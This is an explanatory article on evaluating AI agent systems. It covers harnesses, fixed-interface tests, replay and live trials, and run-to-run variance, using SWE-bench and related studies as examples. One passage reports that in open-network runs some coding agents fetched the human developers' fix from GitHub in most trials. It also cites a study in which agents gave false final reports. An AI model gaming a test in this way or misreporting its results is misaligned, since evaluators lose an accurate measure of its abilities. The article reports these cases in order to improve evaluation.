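# How AI agent systems are evaluated: fixed-interface tests, replayed runs and live trials

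## What an agent system is and what its score describes

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software that lets the model act. The model takes in text and produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as computer commands or database queries, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next action. Companies use agent systems to write and repair software, answer customers, research questions on the web and operate other programs. People who build or buy these systems evaluate them to choose between models, to see whether a change to the software helped, or to judge whether a system is ready for real work.

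Testing an agent system takes more than grading an answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains that an agent changes its surroundings and adapts to what it finds as it works, so an early mistake can spread into later steps. The result also depends on much besides the model, as following one agent through one task will show.

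### One agent and one coding task

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them), tests whether AI systems can repair real software. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a problem that someone reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, and has a known solution, the change that human developers made.

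The task astropy-12907 comes from Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Astropy users can combine simple mathematical functions into compound ones, and a routine called `separability_matrix` reports which outputs of a compound function depend on which inputs. According to the issue, when one compound function sits inside another, the routine shows outputs that each depend on a single input as depending on two.

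The language model cannot fix this alone. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as having no memory between calls and no means of acting. The *harness*, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies both. It provides prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. The core of mini-swe-agent, a very small harness from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, is about 100 lines of Python.

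The harness starts by building a prompt from general instructions and the text of the issue. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reproduces one mini-swe-agent prompt, which instructs the model to inspect the code, reproduce the problem if possible, edit only the source files that need it, and run whatever tests it can find. The model replies with a command, which the harness runs in the *environment*, meaning whatever the agent acts on. Here it is a container, a sealed-off software installation that holds Astropy as it was just before the human fix. The harness then adds the command and its output to the conversation and calls the model again.

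Published traces of agents on this task are broadly similar. In one from *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), the agent first searches for `separability_matrix` and then opens `separable.py`, the file that defines it. The search leads to a helper routine, `_cstack`, which joins the matrices of two functions placed side by side. An agent in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) pauses the program inside `_cstack` and compares the routine's input with its output. The inner function's matrix starts with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which means each output depends only on its own input, but `_cstack` turns it into a block of ones. The error comes from a single line that fills the block with 1s instead of copying in the matrix called `right`. In a trace from *SWE-DIVE* (2026), the agent fixes the line by changing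 the `1` at the end to `right`.

When the model signals that it has finished, the harness outputs a patch, a file listing the changed lines. The loop also ends if the agent uses up its *budget*, the limit on its steps, time, tokens or money. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) allowed mini-swe-agent 75 steps per attempt. Wiedmann and colleagues, whose agents had to operate specialist scientific models, set limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes instead, because a step could range from a quick look at a file to retraining a model.

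The last part is the *grader*, the procedure that decides whether the attempt succeeded. SWE-bench applies the patch to the original code and runs two sets of tests, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has examined the benchmark. Tests in the first set failed because of the bug and should now pass, while tests in the second passed before and should still pass. Some of these tests came with the human fix, and the agent never sees them. The agent's own claim to have fixed the bug doesn't affect the result, and neither does the reason for a failure. Bruno and colleagues counted wrong patches, empty patches, exhausted step limits and broken connections to the model as unsuccessful, which is common practice and means that a zero can have very different causes.

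A *task* is a problem with a defined starting point and a test of success, and one attempt at it is a *trial*. One trial on every task in a test set makes a *run*, and a *rerun* repeats the run with nothing changed. Reruns can give different results because the model normally picks its words partly at random. (Many papers call a single trial a run, and the phrase "recorded run" follows that looser use.) A *configuration* is one model in one harness with one fixed group of settings. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many details a configuration can include. The study used mini-swe-agent version 2.4.6 with its default prompts and the model Qwen3.6-27B in a compressed number format. It also fixed the program that served the model, the length of text the model could take in, the randomness of its word choice (a "temperature" of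 0.70) and a limit of 100 steps. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times, for a total of 1,200 trials, or eight runs.

### Why the score belongs to the whole arrangement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the loop out in symbols, and the notation makes the model's share of it easy to locate. At step t the environment is in some state eₜ, here the current contents of the Astropy files. It emits a raw signal xₜ, such as the output of a command. The harness converts the signal into an observation, then assembles a context cₜ from the goal, the observations so far and any records it has kept. The model receives this context and draws a proposal from a probability distribution:

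yₜ ~ M(· | cₜ)

The harness controls what happens to the proposal. If it executes an action aₜ, the environment moves to its next state, eₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | eₜ, aₜ), and the cycle repeats.

The model M appears in only one line. All its information about the task comes through cₜ, which the harness composes, and each of its proposals passes through the harness before reaching the environment. The harness also handles observations, controls retries and stopping, translates proposals into actions, stores records, and enforces permissions and limits. Zhang and colleagues place the environment and the success criteria outside the harness, so someone has to choose those as well.

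Different harness choices can lead the same model to take different actions. mini-swe-agent keeps the entire conversation and runs every command separately, so a change of directory in one command does not carry over to the next. Another harness might shorten long outputs to save space. If the faulty line of `_cstack` were in the part it removed, the model would have to find the line some other way and might run out of steps first. Harnesses can also handle a command with a small formatting error differently. One might reject it, another might repair it silently, and a third might return the error message and let the model try again. Each of these decisions changes the model's next context, which in turn affects every later one.

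Shen and colleagues define the pass rate p(x) as the probability that a given agent, including its harness, solves task x within the budget. The usual benchmark score, the percentage of tasks solved, estimates the average of p(x) over the test set. A new model, a new prompt, a stricter grader or a higher step limit can each change p(x), and therefore the score.

Scores are often published with only the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects to this practice and points out that readers use the same number for three incompatible purposes: comparing models, tracking the field's progress, and deciding which agent to deploy. Disclosing the harness would help readers see what produced the number, but they would still need to know which comparison the evaluator meant to make.

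### The candidate and the condition policy

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that two choices determine which comparison a score can support. The first is the *candidate*, the thing being compared, which can be a model inside a shared harness or a complete agent system. The evaluator must declare which components belong to it. The second is the *condition policy*, the rule for everything outside the candidate. The evaluator either holds those factors fixed (or matches them as closely as possible) or deliberately varies them over a list drawn up in advance. Two kinds of candidate and two policies give four classes of comparison.

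| Candidate | Outside factors fixed or matched | Outside factors varied over a declared list |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a shared harness | Which model does better in this harness? | Does the finding about the model hold across the listed conditions? |
| A complete agent system | Which system does better under common rules? | Does the finding about the system hold across the listed conditions? |

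The leaderboard that runs many models in mini-swe-agent belongs in the upper left cell. *Harness-Bench* (2026) belongs in the lower left because every configuration gets the same task files and starting environment but keeps its own prompts, tools and ways of recovering from errors. Zhu and colleagues call the right-hand column robustness.

The same component can play different roles in different cells. When the candidate is a model, the prompt lies outside it, so an evaluator who rewords the prompt is testing the model's robustness. When the candidate is a complete system, the prompt is part of it, and rewording the prompt produces a different candidate. A systematic difference that is neither part of the candidate nor a planned variation is a confound. For example, Bruno et al. and Shen et al. both ran mini-swe-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people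 had checked, but one team allowed 75 steps and the other 100, and they selected different tasks. If we compared one model's score from the first study with another model's score from the second, we couldn't separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the models.

Zhu and colleagues compare agent evaluation to motor racing. Engineers can measure two engines on a test bench under the same load, or time two cars around a circuit. Both measurements are sound, but a faster lap does not show that the car has the better engine.

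### Scores of 62 and 58

The main example is two language models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, the first model solved four more than the second, a gap of four percentage points ("points").

If both models ran in the same harness, with the same tools, environment, grader and budget, the gap compares the models, and the first did better in that configuration. Whether a four-task gap is more than luck depends on how many tasks and trials the scores are based on. The configuration matters because a harness that keeps the whole conversation may favour a model that copes well with long texts, and the order could change in a harness that supplies short summaries.

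Now suppose that each model is tested in an agent that its developers tuned for it. The scores then compare two complete systems, and the better model may be in the lower-scoring one. In a hypothetical example, the first model scores 55 in a shared harness and the second scores 57. If tuning adds seven points to the first and one to the second, the results are 62 and 58. A company choosing between the two finished products can use those scores. A company that wants a model for its own software would be misled by them, because the second model scored higher in the shared harness.

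To test robustness, the evaluator might announce step limits of 50, 100 and 200 and run both candidates under each. Suppose the first candidate scores 45, 62 and 66 and the second scores 56, 58 and 59 (again invented figures). The first leads at the two higher limits but loses clearly at the lowest. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting such a result as a range over the declared conditions, here 45 to 66 for the first candidate and 56 to 59 for the second. The better choice depends on how many steps the user can allow.

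An evaluator who follows this scheme still has to decide what counts as part of the candidate, and some cases are debatable. For example, some companies that provide access to models filter requests before the model generates anything, and a blocked request counts as a failed task unless someone logs it separately. The filter may as well be part of the model for a customer who can reach the model only through that company, but it is interference for a researcher studying the model itself. The scheme doesn't settle such cases, but it requires the evaluator to state the choice made.

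A more basic objection to comparing models in a shared reference harness is that few people use one, since they work with production agents. Zhu and colleagues answer that production agents are the right candidates for comparing systems but often poor settings for comparing models, because a test in a harness built around one model may mainly measure how well another model fits that harness. This is a fair answer, but reference harnesses have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues concede that they are not neutral and may suit some model families better than others. Trying the models in several harnesses reduces the problem, but it takes more runs and moves the study into the right-hand column of the table. A test with a clear candidate and condition policy can still be poor if its tasks are unrepresentative, its grader is wrong, or the answers were in the model's training data.

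### Three methods of evaluation

Evaluators assess agent systems mainly through fixed-interface tests, replayed runs and live trials. They often use results from one method to predict results in another. For example, a team may pick a model by its benchmark score and expect it to serve customers well. *Transfer* is the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another.

A *fixed-interface test* gives every model the same harness, tools, environment, grader and budget, as in the first reading of the 62 and 58. It shows which model does better in that arrangement.

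*Replay* starts from the record of an earlier attempt. The evaluator restores the environment to its state at a chosen step, for instance by rerunning the recorded commands, and can then let an agent continue from there. Evaluators can use this to test what would have happened from that step with a different model, a different prompt or another try. Shen and colleagues use replay to find the step at which a failing agent lost its chance of success.

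A *live trial* runs the agent system on real tasks, or in a real environment that keeps changing, to test whether it does the job under the conditions in which people will rely on it. Customers, websites and markets change during the trial, so two systems rarely face identical circumstances. The evaluator can still give both systems the same access, grader, budget and mix of tasks.

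## Tests that hold the interface fixed

A fixed-interface test changes the model and nothing else. Written in full, the pass rate p(x) is p(x; M, H, E, G, B), where the letters after the semicolon stand for the model, harness, environment, grader and budget. For two models M₁ and M₂, the test estimates the average over all tasks of

p(x; M₁, H, E, G, B) − p(x; M₂, H, E, G, B)

H, E, G and B are identical in both terms, so only the models or chance can produce a difference.

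A fixed-interface test uses the same procedure for every model to turn the history of commands and outputs into the next prompt. Two models given the same GitHub issue will usually type different commands and get different outputs, so their later prompts will differ too. The evaluator has to fix the whole procedure, including the parts that matter only when something goes wrong.

### mini-swe-agent as a shared interface

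SWE-bench mainly aimed to evaluate language models, but its leaderboard accepted any system that could repair code. Entries ranged from simple loops to systems that made several attempts and reviewed them, so a high rank could come from the model or from the engineering around it. SWE-bench therefore added a ranking in which every model runs in mini-swe-agent with the same configuration.

In mini-swe-agent, the model's only tool is the bash command line, so it has to write its own commands to read, search or edit files. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in this harness and in two full coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The settings they list show how little mini-swe-agent adds. Its standing instructions and tool definition take up about 800 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code.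 It cuts the middle out of any single output longer than 10,000 characters but otherwise keeps the whole conversation, so a trial ends once the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once.

Even this interface has changed. Releases numbered 1.x pick the command out of the model's written reply and set the temperature to 0 where the model allows it. Releases numbered 2.x have the model call the tool in a structured format and leave the temperature unset. SWE-bench warns that results from the two series are not necessarily comparable and prints the release number with each score. Its maintainers also say they don't tune the configuration to raise scores.

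### What has to stay the same

*Decoding settings* control how a model produces its words. They include the temperature, the longest reply allowed, and the amount of reasoning before an answer. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on 45 hard tasks fell by 11 points in mini-swe-agent and rose by 2.2 and 3.4 points in the other two harnesses. The 11-point drop amounts to five tasks, so chance may explain part of it. The serving software, which runs the model and answers the harness's requests, also matters because it can drop a setting without warning. For example, Claude Code sends a level of reasoning effort with its requests, but the widely used server vLLM ignores it, so an evaluator who reported that level would be listing a setting that had no effect.

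Two models can get different prompts in the same harness. OpenCode, for example, chooses its standing instructions by matching the model's name against patterns, though all the models that Liu and Han tested happened to get the default. An extra instruction can shift the score by a few points. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had one model write a repair plan of at most eight steps before it changed any code. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.0% to 48.4% in Claude Code and from 35.8% to 38.0% in OpenCode.

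The way a harness handles memory can affect results when conversations get long. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 trials in mini-swe-agent ended because the conversation outgrew the context window, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense old material, lost at most one. Most of those 11 trials were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses, so the effect on its score was smaller than the count suggests. The effect can be large when the window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared a harness that keeps the full history with one that shortens old tool results and reacts when the agent stalls or repeats itself, and reported that the second nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window.

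The interface also includes the list of tools and their descriptions. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 454 business-software tasks. The model solved 26.0% of them when it was given only the tools each task required and 30.2% when it was given the full catalogue, but the runs with the full catalogue used almost three times as many tokens.

Parsing rules determine whether the harness recognises a command. Thangarajah and colleagues found that the model SWE-Lego scored 44.2% in Claude Code but 8.4% in OpenCode, which could not parse the format of the model's tool calls. Retry rules can also affect results. If a reply hits the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 easier tasks that could be scored, 34 OpenCode trials ended on a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

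The environment must start in the same state for every model, and the grader must check the work in the environment the agent left. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes two harnesses that gave the agent one copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. Environments also drift after release as outside software changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including faulty instructions and graders as well as environment problems. Their repairs raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, so scores from the old and repaired versions can't be compared directly, but the agents' ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958).

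### Limits on memory, time and steps

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how scores change when only the container's resources vary. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting capped processor and memory use at each task's recommended allowance and killed the container as soon as it went over. The loosest had no cap, and its score was 6 points higher than the strictest setting's.

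Extra resources reduced faults and let agents use more demanding methods. As resources rose to about three times the recommended level, crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score changed no more than it would by chance, because most of the crashed trials were failing anyway. Beyond that level, faults fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that needed more resources than they had before. On a task that requires fitting a statistical model, for example, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others code the mathematics using what is already installed. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model scores higher, even though it is the same for both.

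The effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resources are documented and matched.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, chose limits that did not affect the scores, and gave every task eight hours. They now treat any change to the agent's resources as a new version that requires new runs. Even generous limits can affect some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes reached the time limit or its maximum reply length. The maintainers had not enabled an option for longer replies, which might have helped it.

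A time limit lowers an agent's score only if the agent would have succeeded with more time. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit for one model from 96 minutes to ten hours, no trials timed out, but the agent passed only 32 of 89 trials instead of 31. A step limit can lower scores more for a model that works in small steps, since a model that chains several commands into one step can do more within the same limit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps on the hard tasks in mini-swe-agent, so the 100-step limit that Shen and colleagues used would have ended many of those trials early.

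### Searching the live web or a fixed collection

The web is the hardest environment to hold fixed. In BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents search the live web for answers that are hard to find but short and easy to check. Two models tested a month apart search different versions of the web, because pages change or vanish, search engines reorder their results, and someone may post the benchmark's answers.

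BrowseComp-Plus, which other researchers published later that year, reuses 830 of the questions but has every agent search one stored collection of about 100,000 documents. The collection includes evidence that people had checked and misleading documents on similar subjects. An evaluator can test a new model a year later and know that it had the same pages available as earlier models. The search program has to stay fixed too, since it controls which of those pages the agent can read. This setup doesn't test how the agent copes with the open web. BrowseComp is therefore better suited to checking whether a product finds things online today, while BrowseComp-Plus is better suited to comparing how well models search.

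Live access can distort a coding test in the same way. In early runs, Liu and Han left the network open. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the human developers' fix from GitHub. Of the scored trials in which it did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials. A ranking from these runs would have reflected both skill at repairing code and readiness to look up the answer. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the network instead of relying on the prompt to prevent its use.

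### A conclusion about one interface

With all of this fixed and enough trials to rule out luck, the evaluator can conclude that one model beats another *under this interface*. That qualifier is easy to omit, but a few difficult cases show why it matters.

In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), two small models, Seed-Coder-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored about the same in a minimal harness, at 5.0% and 4.1%. Seed-Coder produced no patches in the OpenHands and Qwen Code harnesses because all 1,000 of its trials in each ended in a harness error. Qwen3 met the same error in 61 of 1,000 trials in OpenHands and 287 of 999 in Qwen Code. Qwen3 therefore beat Seed-Coder in OpenHands, but that result doesn't show which model is better at repairing code. The researchers recorded the Seed-Coder results as unmeasurable, which is sensible for comparing models, but a customer who has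 to use OpenHands would want to know that Seed-Coder produced no patches there.

### When the interface lacks information the agent needs

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, reversed the usual design by fixing the model and changing the interface. The study was motivated by the problem of lost replies. Suppose an agent orders a payment and the server makes it, but the confirmation never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. Ordering it again could pay the bill twice, but doing nothing could leave it unpaid.

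Let h and h′ be these two histories, Γ(h) the information that the interface gives the agent after h, and A(h) the set of safe next actions. The agent is stuck when

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The two situations look identical, and no single action is safe in both. A stronger model may guess better, but no model can always be right. The interface's designer can solve this by adding a status query that distinguishes the two situations. Alternatively, the server can accept each payment number only once, so repeating the order is safe in either case.

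Wang tested such mechanisms with three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six kinds of work. Each comparison paired two trials that had the same task, server software, starting state, model and injected fault, and differed only in the interface.

| Change to the interface | Matched pairs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can resume an interrupted operation | 72 | Recovery up 100 points |
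| Operation's state survives a crash of the agent's process | 72 | Recovery up 100 points |
| Interface guards against repeated actions | 72 | Duplicate actions down 56.9 points |
| Interface checks for outdated data and withdrawn permissions | 72 | Unsafe changes down 50.0 points |
| Agent can verify the final state | 144 | False final reports down 27.8 points |
| Agent sees relevant tools instead of the full catalogue | 72 | About 4,013 fewer tokens, with no meaningful loss in finding the right tool |

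These numbers apply when the fault occurs and don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The two 100-point effects also follow almost directly from the design, since Wang removed the mechanism that the agent needed to survive the fault. The benefit of verification varied strongly between models, which is more relevant to model rankings. An interface without verification would widen some gaps between models and narrow others. The evidence for that variation is thin, though, because the analysis covers only eight groups of tasks.

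### When the interface grows

Companies keep adding tools to their agents, so a result measured with last year's tools may not hold with this year's. Ke and colleagues built *EvoHarnessBench* to measure this. They took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and added the tools those tasks require in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed and never removing any. They did the same for *skills* (written procedures that the agent can look up) and for specialist helper agents to which a lead agent hands work. The agent attempts each task at the first stage that has everything the task needs, and again at the last stage, with the full set. In the basic version, a fresh agent starts at every stage, so the model and the task stay the same while the harness grows.

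If Pₜ,ᵢ is the pass rate at stage t on the tasks introduced at stage i, nᵢ is the number of those tasks and T is the last stage, the change on earlier tasks is

Σ nᵢ (P_T,ᵢ − Pᵢ,ᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

with both sums running over all stages before the last. A negative value means that the agent has lost tasks it used to solve. Relative to the starting rate, the largest losses in the paper's closing comparison were 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for helper agents. An overview at the front of the paper gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the direction is clearer than the size. The starting rates were also low. On the benchmark with the 34.7% loss, the agent solved only 4.2% of tasks with all helpers available, and at that level a few tasks make a large percentage.

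The loss on earlier tasks is compatible with GPT-5's higher overall score with the full catalogue, because the two comparisons use different baselines. The overall score is compared with giving each task only the minimum tools it needs, while the loss is measured from the smaller catalogue in which the task first appeared. Extra tools can help on average and still break solutions that used to work. With helper agents, these failures usually happened because the lead agent stopped calling a specialist it needed. Distraction by irrelevant new agents was a less important cause.

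### Models tuned to one harness

Developers often improve a model by training it further on runs recorded in a particular harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four open models trained this way and the two models they were built from. They compared the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved in four harnesses.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
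|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, tuned from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, tuned from it | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, tuned from it | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untuned | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, tuned from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues single out Nebius, which loses 29 points between OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, but two other models lose more. SWE-Lego loses 44 points in OpenCode because of the parser, and Nex-N1 loses 35 in mini-swe-agent. Sound fixed-interface tests can also rank the same models differently. Of the four tuned models, Nex-N1 is the best in Claude Code and the worst in mini-swe-agent.

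*DCAS* attributes the fall to tuning, which it says teaches a model one harness's planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, that fit other harnesses badly. The table only partly supports this. Measured in points, every tuned model's score varies more across harnesses than that of the model it came from. But untuned Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-swe-agent, a larger share than any tuned model loses there, so some of the fall must come from how demanding a bare command line is for models of this size. The tuned models' OpenHands scores are also published figures that the team did not rerun. Even so, the tuned model beats its starting point in 15 of the 16 comparisons, the exception being SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

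Other studies disagree about how well such gains carry over to other harnesses. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in one harness, and its scores rose by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had never used. In *CoTrace* (2026), a tuned model scored 24.7% in mini-swe-agent, 10 points below its untuned version, but 35.0% in a harness developed along with it. The main problem seems to have been failure to finish tasks, since the number that ended without any patch fell from 155 to 64. Training in several harnesses helps, but scores can still vary widely between them. Nex-N1 learned from runs in many formats, and its scores still range from 15.6% to 50.8%.

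### The case against a shared harness

Critics object that no shared harness is neutral, and Zhu and colleagues concede this. One reason is that some models have already been trained on the interface used in the test. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists mini-swe-agent among the harnesses in which the model trained, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training data that included mini-swe-agent runs. A harness built for one model can also lower another model's score. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), software that automatically improves harnesses for security work produced one for Muse-Glimmer-30B. GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.2 points lower in that harness than in its ordinary one, while Gemma-4-31B gained 24.5 points from it and 32.2 from one built for Gemma itself.

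The critics also complain that if every model has to run in the same simple loop, nobody gets credit for better ways to handle memory or recover from errors, and the ranking may understate what a model can do in a well-made product. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-swe-agent and 63.7% in its maker's own harness. Newer models do not always show such a gap. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 three times on 53 tasks, and both scored 75.5% in mini-swe-agent. In their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8%.

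The usual reply is to keep separate rankings for models and for complete systems. SWE-bench already does this by letting visitors view either the mini-swe-agent results alone or the full list of agents. A team with a better harness can then compete in the systems ranking, which answers the complaint about incentives. But a model trained in mini-swe-agent keeps its advantage in the model ranking, so the complaint about neutrality remains. Evaluators can at least state which harnesses each model was trained in, when developers disclose this. If a second harness changes the order, as it did for Nex-N1, they should publish both results and not name an overall winner.

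## Repeated runs and the smallest difference a test can detect

Even in a fixed-interface test, the same model can get a different score when it is rerun. To tell whether one model beats another, the evaluator needs to know how much scores usually vary between reruns.

### Why identical runs give different results

Reruns can differ even at a temperature of 0, where the serving software always takes the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the changed token then becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. Repeatedly replaying a run from one recorded step can show how much of the variation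 comes from the serving software.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two trials of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The model produced the same text for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one trial and "Let me check" in the other. After "search" it looked for the relevant code in a single file, put its new method in the wrong place and broke the program. After "check" it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

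The team ran three models in two harnesses, each at temperature 0 and at the model's recommended temperature, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Temperature 0 never reduced the standard deviation, and in one of the harnesses it lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

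Only the tasks that an agent sometimes solves contribute to this variation. If task i has pass rate pᵢ and the trials are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score over N tasks is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

A task that the agent always or never solves adds no variation to its score between runs. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 150 tasks in a 500-task test, and always or never solved each of the others, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be about 1.2 percentage points.

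An agent's total score can stay nearly the same across runs even when the set of tasks it solves changes a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. Its other figures imply that two of these runs had different outcomes on about 36 tasks on average, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. That many differences would normally produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. The six runs had a standard deviation of only 0.5, so another six would probably vary more.

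A developer can find the cause of some of the variation in the logs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 trials of GPT-4o on a data-collection task. In every trial, GPT-4o first requested page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. It solved the task in 14 trials, where it tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the other 16, it repeated the request for page 0 four to nine times and then submitted no data. The service's error message marked the request as worth retrying, so a clearer message might remove much of the variation.

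### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p and makes k independent trials. The chance that at least one succeeds is *pass@k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *pass^k*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with an 80% success rate has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of succeeding at least once in four independent runs, which is pass@4, but only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding in all four, which is pass^4.

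In practice nobody knows p. The evaluator runs each of N tasks m times, counts the successes cᵢ on each, and works out what share of all possible groups of k trials contains at least one success, or nothing but successes. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimators are

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

If an agent solves one task in 8 of 10 trials, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Calculating 0.8⁴ instead gives 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky count raises the result by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

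Both measures have to be calculated task by task, because an average score does not determine either one. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 has a pass@4 and a pass^4 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%. Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%.

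pass@k suits work in which something dependable can pick out a good attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can ask for five patches and keep one that passes. Without such a check the extra attempts are worth little, since a user who picks one at random is back to the ordinary success rate. pass^k suits repeated work that nobody reviews. It comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and four customers with the same refund request should all get the right answer. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both measures alongside the single-trial rate.

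### Measuring reliability

Getting the same result each time is one part of what engineers call reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What the measures compare | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and resource use across trials | Five trials of each task |
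| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | Deliberate changes, including faults with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence and its actual success (calibration, discrimination and a combined score) | Agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how badly | GPT-4o reads the record and judges it |

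Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of trials that succeeded. It equals 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves in half the trials. Of the two agents with an 80% average, the one that always solves the same 80 tasks would score 1 and the other 0.36. The measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few trials. With five trials, a task with a 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average, rather than 0.

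A calibrated agent succeeds on 70% of the tasks where it reports 70% confidence. But if it reports 70% on every task, the user can't tell which answers to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent reports higher confidence on the tasks it solves than on those it fails.

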